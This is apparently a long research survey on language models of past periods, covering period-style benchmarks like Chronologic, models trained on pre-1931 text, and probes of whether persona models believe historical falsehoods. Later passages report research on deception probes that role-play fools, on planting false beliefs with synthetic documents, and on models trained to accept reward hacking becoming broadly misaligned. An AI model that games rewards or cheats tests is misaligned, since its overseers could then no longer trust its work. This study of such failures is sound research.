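The original model was probably trained on all of these translations, so a lower loss on a "new" passage might partly reflect memorization. Testing the models on text they generated themselves avoids this problem, as would commissioning living translators to translate something for the first time. The translators also worked several generations apart, so "till" could be a sign of Garnett's period as much as of Garnett's own style.

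Studies with human readers could test this without new models or new imitations. For Han Kang, readers would compare the existing imitations with a second translator's version of the same passage. If the fine-tuned model's lead over the human writers shrank, then part of its fidelity score had reflected fidelity to the style of Han Kang's translator, Deborah Smith.

None of the studies described above uses the crossed design on a language model. Hoover's classifiers come closest. Money can't be much of an obstacle. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning and generation at $81 per author, so one run of all four models would cost about $324.

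## Models of a past period: its prose or its knowledge

People who build a model of a past period want it to write as people wrote then, and many also want it to know what people knew and share their assumptions. Historians can retrain a model with one thing changed, an experiment they can't run on the past itself. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, give the example of the "New Woman" novels, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. A researcher could train one model with these novels and another without them, then compare what the two models write about marriage.

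An ordinary language model is a poor tool for representing what people knew in a past period because its training text also covers later events. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare it to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot unlearn the Second World War and the Holocaust.

One solution is to train a model from scratch on old text alone. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie 1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They hope to test, among other things, whether such a model can come up with inventions made after its cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller model, with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does the same for Polish text from before 1918.

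Fine-tuning a modern model on old text is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Underwood and colleagues paid $29.50 to fine-tune a commercial model on about 200 passages, and put the cost of training even a small, rather incoherent model from scratch at $1,440. But fine-tuning leaves much of the original model's knowledge in place. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* that only training restricted to text from the period guarantees that nothing later gets into the model.

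### What comes with a period

A page from 1900 differs from a web page in many ways, and a model can learn any of them. Spelling, such as "to-day", is the easiest difference to see, while diction is subtler. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an 1888 medical textbook that calls the ventricular stroke the "real cause" of blood flow, whereas a modern chatbot calls the heart's contraction its "primary driver".

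A model trained on old text also learns the genres of print, because most of the old text available for training was printed, much of it in books. It can learn scanning errors too. In one machine transcription of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "the people" has become "^he people", and much of the page is worse. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%. According to Luo and colleagues, a model of London English from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

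A model of a past period can also learn the facts and attitudes of the time. In 1914 Alsace was German, and many writers blamed beri-beri, a nutritional deficiency, on a fungus. Descriptions of places outside Europe tended to include racial generalisations. Someone who wants a pastiche may need only the period's spelling and diction, but a historian who asks what a doctor in 1914 would have advised for beri-beri needs a model that has learned the fungus theory.

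Underwood and colleagues showed how easily a model can learn a period's prose without its knowledge. They asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914, and used a separate program to estimate the date of each continuation. They then compared these dates with the program's estimates for genuine passages, using a measure that is 0 when the two sets of dates are distributed identically. GPT-4o scored 0.310 after seeing one example of period prose and 0.350 after seeing twenty. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.002 after fine-tuning on about two thousand passages.

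The fine-tune was almost perfect by that measure. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on answers to questions about subjects that people now understand differently. Expert readers saw four unlabelled answers to each question, three from models and one from a period source, and tried to pick the genuine one. They picked it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. The readers detected something that the dating program could not, but the test doesn't show whether it was a wrong fact, a modern attitude or prose that didn't fit the period.

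### How Chronologic asks and scores

The same three researchers and four others built Chronologic to measure these things separately. Its 866 questions, based on 187 texts, are about the English-speaking world from 1831 to 1930.

| Group | Questions | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 359 | Supply a missing phrase or sentence | A clause missing from a 1910 book on Argentina |
| Generation | 273 | Write a short passage or a line of dialogue that fits a context | What a theosophical magazine would say in 1903 about the soul after death |
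| Knowledge and inference | 234 | Give a fact, work something out, or decline to answer | The advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, for a 1924 radio handbook (nobody had invented it yet) |

Each question comes with a description of its context, such as the date, the genre and the author's nationality or occupation. The context matters because people of the same date disagreed. An Indian nationalist historian of 1922 and a British colonial commission of 1882 gave nearly opposite answers about how central the British politician Macaulay was to Western education in India. When the researchers shuffled the contexts, GPT-5.4's score fell by 6 to 14 points in each group.

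Chronologic scores models in two ways. In free generation, the model writes its own answer and other models judge it. Likelihood scoring uses answers supplied with each question, of which at least one is genuine and three to seven are wrong or anachronistic ones, called distractors. A program calculates the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to each answer, and treats the answer with the highest average as the model's choice. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers used this method only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

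### Qwen before and after

One of these was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small modern model, now well out of date. Underwood and colleagues trained it further on 119 books from 1875 to 1924 (about 14.6 million tokens) and a small amount of instruction data. None of the books were sources for the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model preferred a genuine answer. It also includes Talkie and its "modern twin", which Talkie's makers built to the same design but trained on web text.

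| Model | Cloze | Constrained generation | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Talkie 1930, before chat training | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |

Each question has one genuine answer and three to seven distractors, so random guessing would be right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. The original Qwen did worse than that on cloze questions, so it was favoring wrong answers. Underwood and colleagues attribute this to style, which can determine the likelihood a model assigns to a long answer.

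Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that a genuine answer has 30 tokens, of which 2 carry the point and 28 are wording. A wrong answer in modern prose is built the same way. The model strongly prefers the right point, with a log-probability of −1 per token against −5 for the wrong one. It also slightly prefers modern wording, at −2.5 per token against −3 for period wording. The averages are:

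Genuine answer: (2 × −1 + 28 × −3) / 30 = −2.87

Wrong modern answer: (2 × −5 + 28 × −2.5) / 30 = −2.67

The wrong answer scores higher because the model's small preference for modern wording applies to 28 tokens, while its large preference for the right point applies to only 2. If fine-tuning reverses the preference in wording and changes nothing else, the genuine answer scores higher, with an average of −2.40 against −3.13. The same change would hardly affect an answer such as "Duke of Anjou" (the title of Philip V of Spain before he became king), because nearly all of its tokens express the point.

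Qwen's results fit this account. Its cloze accuracy quadrupled, while its accuracy on knowledge and inference questions, many of which have answers only a few words long, fell slightly. The fall was about six questions out of 234, too few to show that fine-tuning did any damage. The books most likely taught Qwen the patterns of period prose and added little to its knowledge.

The table can't prove that interpretation. The answer to a question about Philip V's old title hasn't changed since 1900, so a model could learn much of what was specific to that time without doing better on such questions. The 119 books also may not have contained the facts that the benchmark tests.

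Evidence about the distractors also points to style. On 346 of the harder questions, under likelihood scoring, distractors written by language models beat the genuine answer 55% of the time, compared with 28% for passages from the same book as the genuine answer and 17% for negated versions of it. The negations keep most of the original wording, and models seldom scored them above the genuine answer. But distractors written for the purpose are also likely to be more relevant to the question than another passage from the same book. Splitting Qwen's gain by type of distractor would help show whether style explains it. If the gain came mostly from questions with machine-written distractors, style would explain it, but a gain against negated answers would need another explanation.

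The two Talkie models serve as a rough control for training from scratch. The one trained on old text did better in all three groups, by 9.9 points on knowledge and inference. So old text can apparently teach period knowledge if a model is trained on enough of it and nothing else. However, Talkie's makers used the Harvard collection that supplied most of Chronologic's sources, so Talkie may have been trained on some of the books behind the questions.

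Luo and colleagues separated subject matter from prose more directly. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday activity. Removing the items on modern subjects hardly changed most models' scores. They then had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the remaining items in older prose. Accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0% for the modern model Qwen3-4B and rose from 36.2% to 40.0% for the 1913 model. The rewriting also changed some of the content ("baking cookies" could become "baking biscuits at the hearth"), but the tasks stayed much the same. A good part of what looks like ability on such a test is therefore familiarity with the prose.

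### The right date without the texture

For free generation, Chronologic measures style in two ways. *Date fidelity* shows how well a model's answers match the date they are supposed to come from. A program estimates the date of each answer, and the researchers rank its error among the errors the program makes on genuine passages of similar date and length. If the answers resemble genuine prose, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. The score depends on W, the distance between the actual ranks and an even spread:

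date fidelity = 100 × (1 − (W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

W₀ is the small distance that genuine passages show by chance, and a W below it gives a score of 100. W reaches 0.5 when all the ranks are at one extreme, which gives a score of 0. If W₀ were 0.02 and W were 0.14, the score would be 75.

*Human authenticity* uses the same scaling with another program, which learned to tell genuine period passages from machine imitations and was right about 88% of the time on passages it had not seen. The other three columns below score the substance of the answers. Claude models assigned these scores, either by comparing an answer with a genuine one or by placing it on a scale of better and worse answers.

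| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 24.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1, original | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |

A dating program assigns almost exactly the right date to answers from Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, but the answers seldom pass for genuine period prose. Underwood and colleagues find that recent models exaggerate the ways old prose differs from modern norms. Their fictional characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women are too pious. A caricature of prose from 1884 can still get the right date because the dating program does not penalize exaggeration.

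A low authenticity score doesn't necessarily mean modern influence, though. Talkie was trained almost entirely on old text and still scored only 32.1. The scoring program seems to detect features common to machine-written text, whatever the training data, and some of the imitations it was trained on were Talkie's own. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving this score much weight because fine-tuning raises it so easily.

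A fine-tune of GPT-4.1 shows how easily a model can learn a period's prose without its knowledge. It was trained on 340 question-and-answer examples from 160 books spread evenly over the century. Authenticity rose from 11.9 to 88.4 and date fidelity from 65.8 to 98.9, but the cloze score fell by 26.7 points. In free generation, the judge for most cloze answers checks whether they make sense in the passage and ignores style. The training examples included cloze questions, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the fall.

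On cloze questions, the fine-tuned Qwen gained 27.6 points when answers were scored by likelihood, while the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 lost nearly as many when a judge scored whether answers made sense. The models and their training also differed, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference, but the results suggest that readers should check how a "period" score was measured before concluding that a model has learned the period.

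GPT-4.1 gained 9.8 points on generation, where fitting the social context counts. The researchers estimate that human readers would reliably prefer one model's answers at a difference of 11 points, so the gain falls just short. Some of it may come from style, but style can carry meaning. The older phrase "real cause" implies that blood flow has only one cause, while "primary driver" allows for others. A model that learns to use the older phrase also learns a little of the older way of explaining things.

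### Later knowledge in models built from old text

Even a model trained from scratch on old books can learn about later events, because collections of old books contain modern introductions, library stamps and misdated volumes. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues report that it also has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany, although they had filtered its training text for anachronisms.

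Luo and colleagues removed stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from the 1913 model's text, then checked for leaks in two ways. They first measured the model's loss on descriptions of 2,344 historical events, in bits per byte to adjust for length. A higher loss means the model predicted the description less well. The average was 1.235 for events before the cutoff and 1.604 for later ones, while a modern model's loss stayed fairly flat across the decades. These results show that most later history is missing, but an average can hide individual leaks.

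They therefore also asked the model about 1,744 of the events. One chat version gave the right year and some further correct detail for 6.2% of the events before the cutoff and 0.1% of those after it, or one event out of 1,168. That seems to show very little leakage, but the model also failed to recall nearly all the earlier events, which should have been in its training text. If it recalls leaked events just as rarely, one recalled event implies about sixteen in the training text.

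Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to their probable sources. The model dated the Czechoslovak republic to 1918, apparently from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The catalogue listed that volume under 1882, the year the series began, so it passed the filter despite being published much later. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that was likewise listed under its first year, 1789. The researchers note that their tests would miss social values from after 1913, which are much harder to detect than a date.

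A model trained only to continue text needs further training before it can hold a conversation, and that training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar old books, but then used Claude to judge Talkie's answers and to chat with it. After this training, a smaller version of Talkie was "speaking in listicles".

Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for their model's training answers. Apart from common function words, each answer could contain only words from the old passage on which it was based, and a program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude wrote new questions for the smaller of two training sets, and a fine-tuned copy of the 1913 model wrote new ones for the larger. Neither set noticeably increased the leaks. Under a looser criterion that didn't require the right year, the model showed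 knowledge of 0.4% of later events before this training, and of 0.6% and 0.3% after training on the two sets.

Even without leaks, chat training can change which period a model seems to belong to. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking Talkie 100 times what year it was and getting a median answer of around 1860. He traces the chatbot's Victorian manner to the etiquette books used in its chat training, one of which dates from 1859. He suggests using court records or apothecaries' manuals instead, which would help test the effect of genre. The name "Talkie 1930" accurately gives the cutoff of the model's training text but is misleading about the period its answers evoke.

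Chat training also changes what a knowledge test measures. Under Chronologic's likelihood scoring, Talkie's accuracy on knowledge and inference fell from 44.0% to 25.1% after chat training. But when Luo and colleagues asked it questions about events before 1930, the share it answered correctly and in detail rose from 2.9% before chat training to 34.5% after. The training evidently hadn't erased Talkie's knowledge. This is another reason not to conclude too much from Qwen's small loss under likelihood scoring.

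### Texts or minds

The strongest case for using period models in research rests on their probabilities. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking statements of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how likely each one is in different decades, countries and genres. This might show that fiction treated as normal some behavior that conduct books still condemned. A commercial chatbot can write one plausible answer, which may be enough for a classroom. But this experiment needs a model whose probabilities match those of the period's writing, and no model they tested is good enough yet.

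Even a perfect model of this kind would only describe texts. Thierry Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) that such models capture the structure of surviving archives but do not simulate past minds or populations. He proposes a "validity ladder" of textual, discursive and population-level claims. In the blood flow example, a textual claim would be that the phrase "real cause" was common in 1888, and a discursive claim would be that medical writers tended to look for a single cause. A population-level claim would be about what people in general believed about the heart, and most of them never published anything about it.

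In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object that Talkie's sources were probably dominated by white, male and elite writers, and that the chatbot presents their views as those of 1930. Asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, Talkie said no, and that the races should be kept apart. A user can't tell from this answer how widely people held that view or who disputed it. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about themselves, they overwhelmingly described themselves as male, and many as physicians, journalists or gentlemen.

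Historians who work from printed sources face the same bias, and Göttlich and colleagues acknowledge it but still expect period models to help reconstruct past "thought worlds". However, a model blends its sources into a single voice, while a historian can trace a view to a particular book and look for another that contradicts it.

Comparing a period model with a modern one doesn't isolate the effect of the period either. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), in which people talked to either a 1930 model or a modern one, notes that the two models also differed in size, training, style and capability. The people talking to the 1930 model knew it was historical, which could have affected them regardless of what it wrote. A fairer comparison would use a modern twin like Talkie's, give both models the same chat training, and give both groups the same introduction.

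## Historical personas: what the model says and what it treats as true

A model fine-tuned to speak as Charles Darwin may say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, the invisible medium that Victorian physicists believed in. The model may treat this claim as true, or it may say it as an actor would, while still treating it as false. Calling it "the Darwin model" could lead someone to assume that it has learned Darwin's beliefs as well as his voice. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested which of these happens.

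They use "belief" as shorthand for what they could measure: how the model represents a claim internally, whether it stands by the claim when challenged, and whether it reasons from it. A model that asserts a claim but fails these tests does not believe it in this sense.

### Two lists of falsehoods

The study has 15 personas. Ten are real people: Herodotus, Thucydides, the medieval scientist Ibn al-Haytham, Machiavelli, Ada Lovelace, Darwin, Tesla, Marie Curie, Alan Turing and Richard Nixon. The other five are generic figures: an Athenian chronicler, an Abbasid philosopher, a Renaissance adviser, a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer.

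For each persona, Claude wrote 120 *era-believed* statements, which are false statements that the person would probably have accepted, such as the one about the aether. It also wrote 120 *era-false* statements, which are false statements that the person would have rejected, on similar topics. (An invented example for Darwin is "Earthworms have backbones.") Half of each list concerns the persona's field and half concerns general knowledge of the era.

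The comparison depends on the statements in both lists being false today. Suppose the researchers had instead compared "Species change through natural selection" with "Earthworms have backbones". Darwin would have accepted the first and rejected the second, but any modern model already treats the first as true and the second as false, so a difference between them would reveal nothing about Darwin. When both statements are false, modern knowledge gives no reason to favour either. If a difference appears once the model takes on the persona, it comes from the persona or from another difference between the lists.

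### Four ways to make a Darwin

Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that is now well out of date, and some used the much smaller Qwen 3 8B. The simplest method was a prompt that described the person's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. In the second method, up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life came before the test, without giving the person's name.

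The third method was fine-tuning on 300 answers that Claude wrote in character. Every persona answered the same questions, such as "Who are you?" and "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?" Darwin's answer to the second recalls decaying leaves in the forests of Brazil. Because the questions also had to suit Nixon and Thucydides, few can have been about scientific theories such as the aether. The training text must therefore have contained far more of Darwin's voice and life than of his mistaken science.

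The fourth method was Open Character Training, which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed for giving chatbots a personality. It has three stages:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements describing the character.
2. A second model answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers them without it. An algorithm called direct preference optimization then makes answers of the first kind more likely relative to answers of the second kind.
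3. The partly trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on all 12,000 texts.

Maiya and colleagues describe the effect as a change of manner more than content. When asked where to buy steroids, their sarcastic, poetic and caring versions of a small Llama model all declined to help, each in its own style. But Sturgeon and colleagues wrote constitutions that covered each persona's worldview and voice, so their character training differed from the 300 answers in what it taught as well as how it taught it.

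### Measuring what a model treats as true

Sturgeon and colleagues built their truth probes from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. They recorded the activations at the last token of each of 800 true and 800 false statements, then fitted a logistic regression to them. The regression multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, with the weights chosen so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores.

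These raw scores have no natural unit, so the researchers rescaled them to put the average false statement at 0 and the average true one at 1:

calibrated score = (raw score − false average) / (true average − false average)

If the false average were −3 and the true average 5, a statement with a raw score of 1 would get a calibrated score of (1 + 3) / 8 = 0.5. The *lift* is the calibrated score after training minus the score before. Fine-tuning can change which pattern of activations corresponds to truth, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

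They adapted two behavioural tests from Slocum and colleagues' work on planted facts, mentioned in the first section. In the *challenge* test, they inserted a false claim as if the model had just made it, then wrote "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the reply defended the claim. In the *generalisation* test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. For example, after a claim that bad air spreads disease, one could ask how to stop a cholera outbreak.

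### Fluent Darwins with modern facts

By ordinary standards, the fine-tuning worked. The fine-tuned Llama models answered in character 98.4% of the time when asked about their name, birthplace, era and so on. On open-ended questions, a judge rated them 86.8 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 59.0 for the prompt alone. With 32 facts in context, the figures were only 50.4% and 30.4.

The table compares the two kinds of character model with a model that the researchers fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which became misaligned on unrelated subjects too.

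| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Probe result for false claims | Claims defended under challenge | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the models were trained on the 300 answers, the falsehoods that people of the era believed scored 0.43 on the calibrated scale, up from about 0.38. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. So the models had learned to talk like historical figures, but their internal treatment of the old errors had hardly changed.

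The fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the era's true statements but only 0.5% of the era-false ones. The prompt for Darwin describes a modest speaker who will "acknowledge uncertainty", and such a person might back down when told that experts disagree. But modesty alone doesn't seem to explain why the models defended true statements so much more often. When they retracted a claim, they often stayed in character.

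The probe results in the table aren't quite comparable. The figure for character training is how much era-believed statements rose relative to era-false ones at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers measured the misaligned model, that figure is +0.201, and fine-tuning on the 300 answers gives −0.029 on the same measure. Character training is therefore further ahead of ordinary fine-tuning than it appears in the table.

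The size of this lead is less certain because it depends heavily on the probe. The layer 56 figure for character training falls to +0.04 with the original model's probe, but rises to +0.39 with that probe's direction and a scale recalculated for the trained model. All of these figures are positive, so era-believed claims probably did move towards "true". On Qwen, the effect was smaller (+0.089), and the models defended 41.6% of the claims.

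The last row also mixes two sets of claims. The lift of +0.28 is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the 56% covers thirteen categories, including plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The misaligned models defended false claims of every kind at high rates, although the probe scores for plain factual errors barely moved. Much of their behaviour therefore reflected a general tendency to defend claims. The character-trained models were more selective, defending 62% of the era-believed claims and 13.5% of the era-false ones. On behaviour alone, they are the better example of a model committed to particular beliefs.

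### The gap of +0.93

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a "protection gap", which is the change in era-believed scores minus the change in era-false scores. The gap is +0.93 for the models trained on 300 answers, which seems to contradict a lift of +0.05.

Part of the explanation is the unit. The gap is in raw probe scores, not on the scale from 0 to 1. It is also large because the era-false scores fell, not because the era-believed scores rose. The researchers give the separate changes for layer 30, where era-believed statements fell by 0.07 and era-false ones by 1.67:

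gap at layer 30 = −0.07 − (−1.67) = +1.60

Scores fell for every type of statement. The largest fall, 2.55, was for simple facts that are true in any era, so a fall can't mean that the model stopped treating a statement as true. Changing the format of the input shifts all the scores, which is why the researchers rely on comparisons between types.

The more serious problem is that the prompt alone produced a gap of +0.86. The researchers tested the models fine-tuned on 300 answers with a persona prompt in place, so training accounts for only about 0.07 of their +0.93 gap. The character-trained models, also tested with the prompt, had a gap of +0.56, less than the prompt alone produced, even though training had changed their behaviour far more than training on 300 answers did. The protection gap is therefore a poor guide to what a model learned in training.

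### Darwin or an educated Victorian?

The generic figures could show whether a "Darwin" model has anything to do with Darwin in particular. Sturgeon and colleagues report separate results for them only for the method that puts facts in context. The table pairs each generic figure with a real person from a similar setting and gives the protection gap at layer 30 of Llama, with 32 facts.

| Real person | Gap | Generic figure | Gap |
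|---|---|---|---|
| Thucydides | +1.14 | Athenian chronicler | +1.12 |
| Ibn al-Haytham | +1.16 | Abbasid philosopher | +1.05 |
| Machiavelli | +0.95 | Renaissance adviser | +0.45 |
| Darwin | +1.09 | Victorian spiritualist | +0.26 |
| Tesla | +1.06 | 1930s radio engineer | +1.24 |

The average is 0.90 for the ten real people and 0.82 for the five generic figures. On Qwen, the generic figures have the higher average, 1.33 against 1.10. These results show no sign that real people have a special effect. The difference between Darwin and the spiritualist is weak evidence of an exception, because a spiritualist is a poor stand-in for an educated Victorian and each persona had its own list of statements.

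A control with shuffled facts also suggests that most of the effect in Llama comes from a general hint that the speaker belongs to the past. The researchers replaced each persona's 32 facts with a mix of facts about the other 14, whose lives ranged from ancient Greece to the Nixon White House. The average gap fell only from 0.88 to 0.67. Encyclopedia facts on subjects such as Antarctica still gave about 0.35. The gap was positive for all 15 personas, although the model never identified itself as some of the more obscure ones. In Qwen, the particular life mattered, since shuffled facts gave −0.27 and the right ones +1.18.

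None of this shows what the fine-tuned Darwin model learned. To test that, we would need claims on which Darwin and his contemporaries disagreed. Darwin thought that the body's cells shed tiny particles that carried heredity, but few others accepted this. Many physicists held that the Earth was no more than about 100 million years old, but Darwin thought it was older. Both claims are false. A model should favour the first if it learned Darwin's views, and the second if it learned those of a typical educated Victorian.

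### What else a truth probe might detect

Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model treats it as true. They offer two pieces of evidence against this. First, they trained another probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. It was right 95.2% of the time, but its direction in the model's activations was unrelated to the truth probe's direction (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction). So the model distinguishes what an era believed from what is true.

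Second, the probe scores predict which claims the models defend. The models trained on 300 answers defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. This could be because plausible claims both score higher and are defended more often, but a weaker relationship remained when the researchers used the change in each claim's score instead of the score itself.

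Three months later, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) replied directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. In half of them, the model played someone who rejects basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Victorian who blames disease on bad air. They then tested eight existing probes for truth, lying and deception, and many failed to flag the false answers, especially when the true answers also followed the persona prompt.

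To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built test sets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", obeys it. A second set made the false answer more likely than the true one, and a third made it the private belief of the character the model was playing. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts, applying a crossed design to the training data by including correct answers that disobeyed an instruction and wrong ones that obeyed it. The new probe passed all three tests.

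Their result suggests another explanation for the protection gap. A persona prompt calls for Darwin's opinions, so a statement about the aether complies with it, but one about earthworms with backbones doesn't. A probe that responds partly to compliance would produce a gap even if the model's treatment of truth had not changed. The unrelated directions described above don't rule this out, because they concern what people believed in that era, not what the prompt calls for.

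Von Klinski and colleagues also object that Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, so it isn't clear that the models would have made them. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with the statements in the model's turn, though the model didn't write those either. This may matter less than it seems, because Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that Gemma 3's activations changed in much the same way whether or not it had written its side of the conversation.

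Those changes were large. After a conversation in which the model's side made mystical claims about chakras and finally called itself a god, the probe scored false answers about chakras above true ones, but its scores for basic science barely changed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play, because a belief would be unlikely to reverse with every turn. A clearly fictional story had much less effect.

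So a higher probe score can mean that a claim is true within the current role. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give another reason to suspect this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, where probes trained on ordinary facts also worked on fictional ones, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". The same probes did little better than chance when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, but a probe trained on all these kinds of statement together did well. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even irrelevant sentences placed before a statement can shift its score considerably.

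These objections weaken the finding about character training more than the one about the 300 answers. A probe that registers role-play as belief would tend to exaggerate the change in a persona model, yet the probe found almost no change after the 300 answers, and the behavioural tests support that result. For character training, the probe result could reflect deeper role-play rather than a new belief. The persona prompt was also present during the test. It can't explain the whole 62.3%, because models with only the prompt defended fewer claims, but a test without it would show how much of the commitment comes from training alone.

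### Whether more training would have done it

Three hundred examples is a small training set, so Sturgeon and colleagues also trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the bad medical advice dataset. The lift rose to +0.17, but the model defended only 3.3% of the claims. The misaligned model in this comparison had a lift of +0.44 and defended 45.8%. This only partly addresses the concern about the small training set, because the experiment covered a single persona and used a twentieth of the learning rate used with the 300 answers.

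Small datasets can change a model more deeply than this. In the study of reactions to everyday events described in the first section, Wu and colleagues used only about 343 replies per belief. When they removed the training prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the model still moved 44 to 88% as far towards the trained belief. But all of those replies reflected the same belief about the self, whereas a persona's answer about the smell of a Brazilian forest contains no mistaken science. The belief "I am incapable" also doesn't contradict anything in a textbook. The number of examples may matter less than what they express and what they have to displace.

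Slocum and colleagues tried to displace facts, and they used far more text. They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with 40,000 synthetic documents for each. Some claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others were false accounts of recent events, subtle technical errors (for example, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) or absurdities. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the planted claims as true, except for the absurd ones. But passing such a probe is a weak test, because the probes did the same for claims that appeared only in a prompt, which models often gave up under pressure.

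In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a probe specifically to pick out the false ones. The probe picked out most of them, but it missed all the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probe picked out. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used this. By their standards, belief in the aether would be hard to plant, because it contradicts what the model has learned from a great deal of text.

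A model can pass behavioural tests for a planted belief without the belief affecting later training as a real one would. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents presenting "reward hacking", which means cheating to pass a task's tests, as acceptable and useful to developers. The model then approved of reward hacking when questioned, applied this view in related tasks and held to it in debate. Next, they trained it on programming problems where cheating was rewarded. Without the documents, learning to cheat made the model misaligned in other ways too, unless it was told in a prompt during training that the cheating was acceptable. The documents should also have prevented this wider misalignment if the model had really absorbed the same message from them, but its misalignment scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55 across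 runs) than without them (0.25 to 0.36).

Other documents did affect what the model learned in later training. They described models that cheat as preferring to judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model didn't have. After learning to cheat, the model showed that preference. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. They tested only one model and one set of programming problems. Training a Darwin model to treat the aether as real would require overriding what it had already learned about light.

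## Preference data collected for a value: length, layout and tone

A developer who wants a model to sound like Darwin can give it text to imitate. Values such as helpfulness and truthfulness are harder to demonstrate, so developers often teach them by comparison. People, or other AI models, see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer trains a *reward model* to predict these choices, then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. With human judges, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The data records which answer won but not why, so the reward model can learn to favour anything that winning answers have in common.

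### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two such scores into the probability that answer A beats answer B:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

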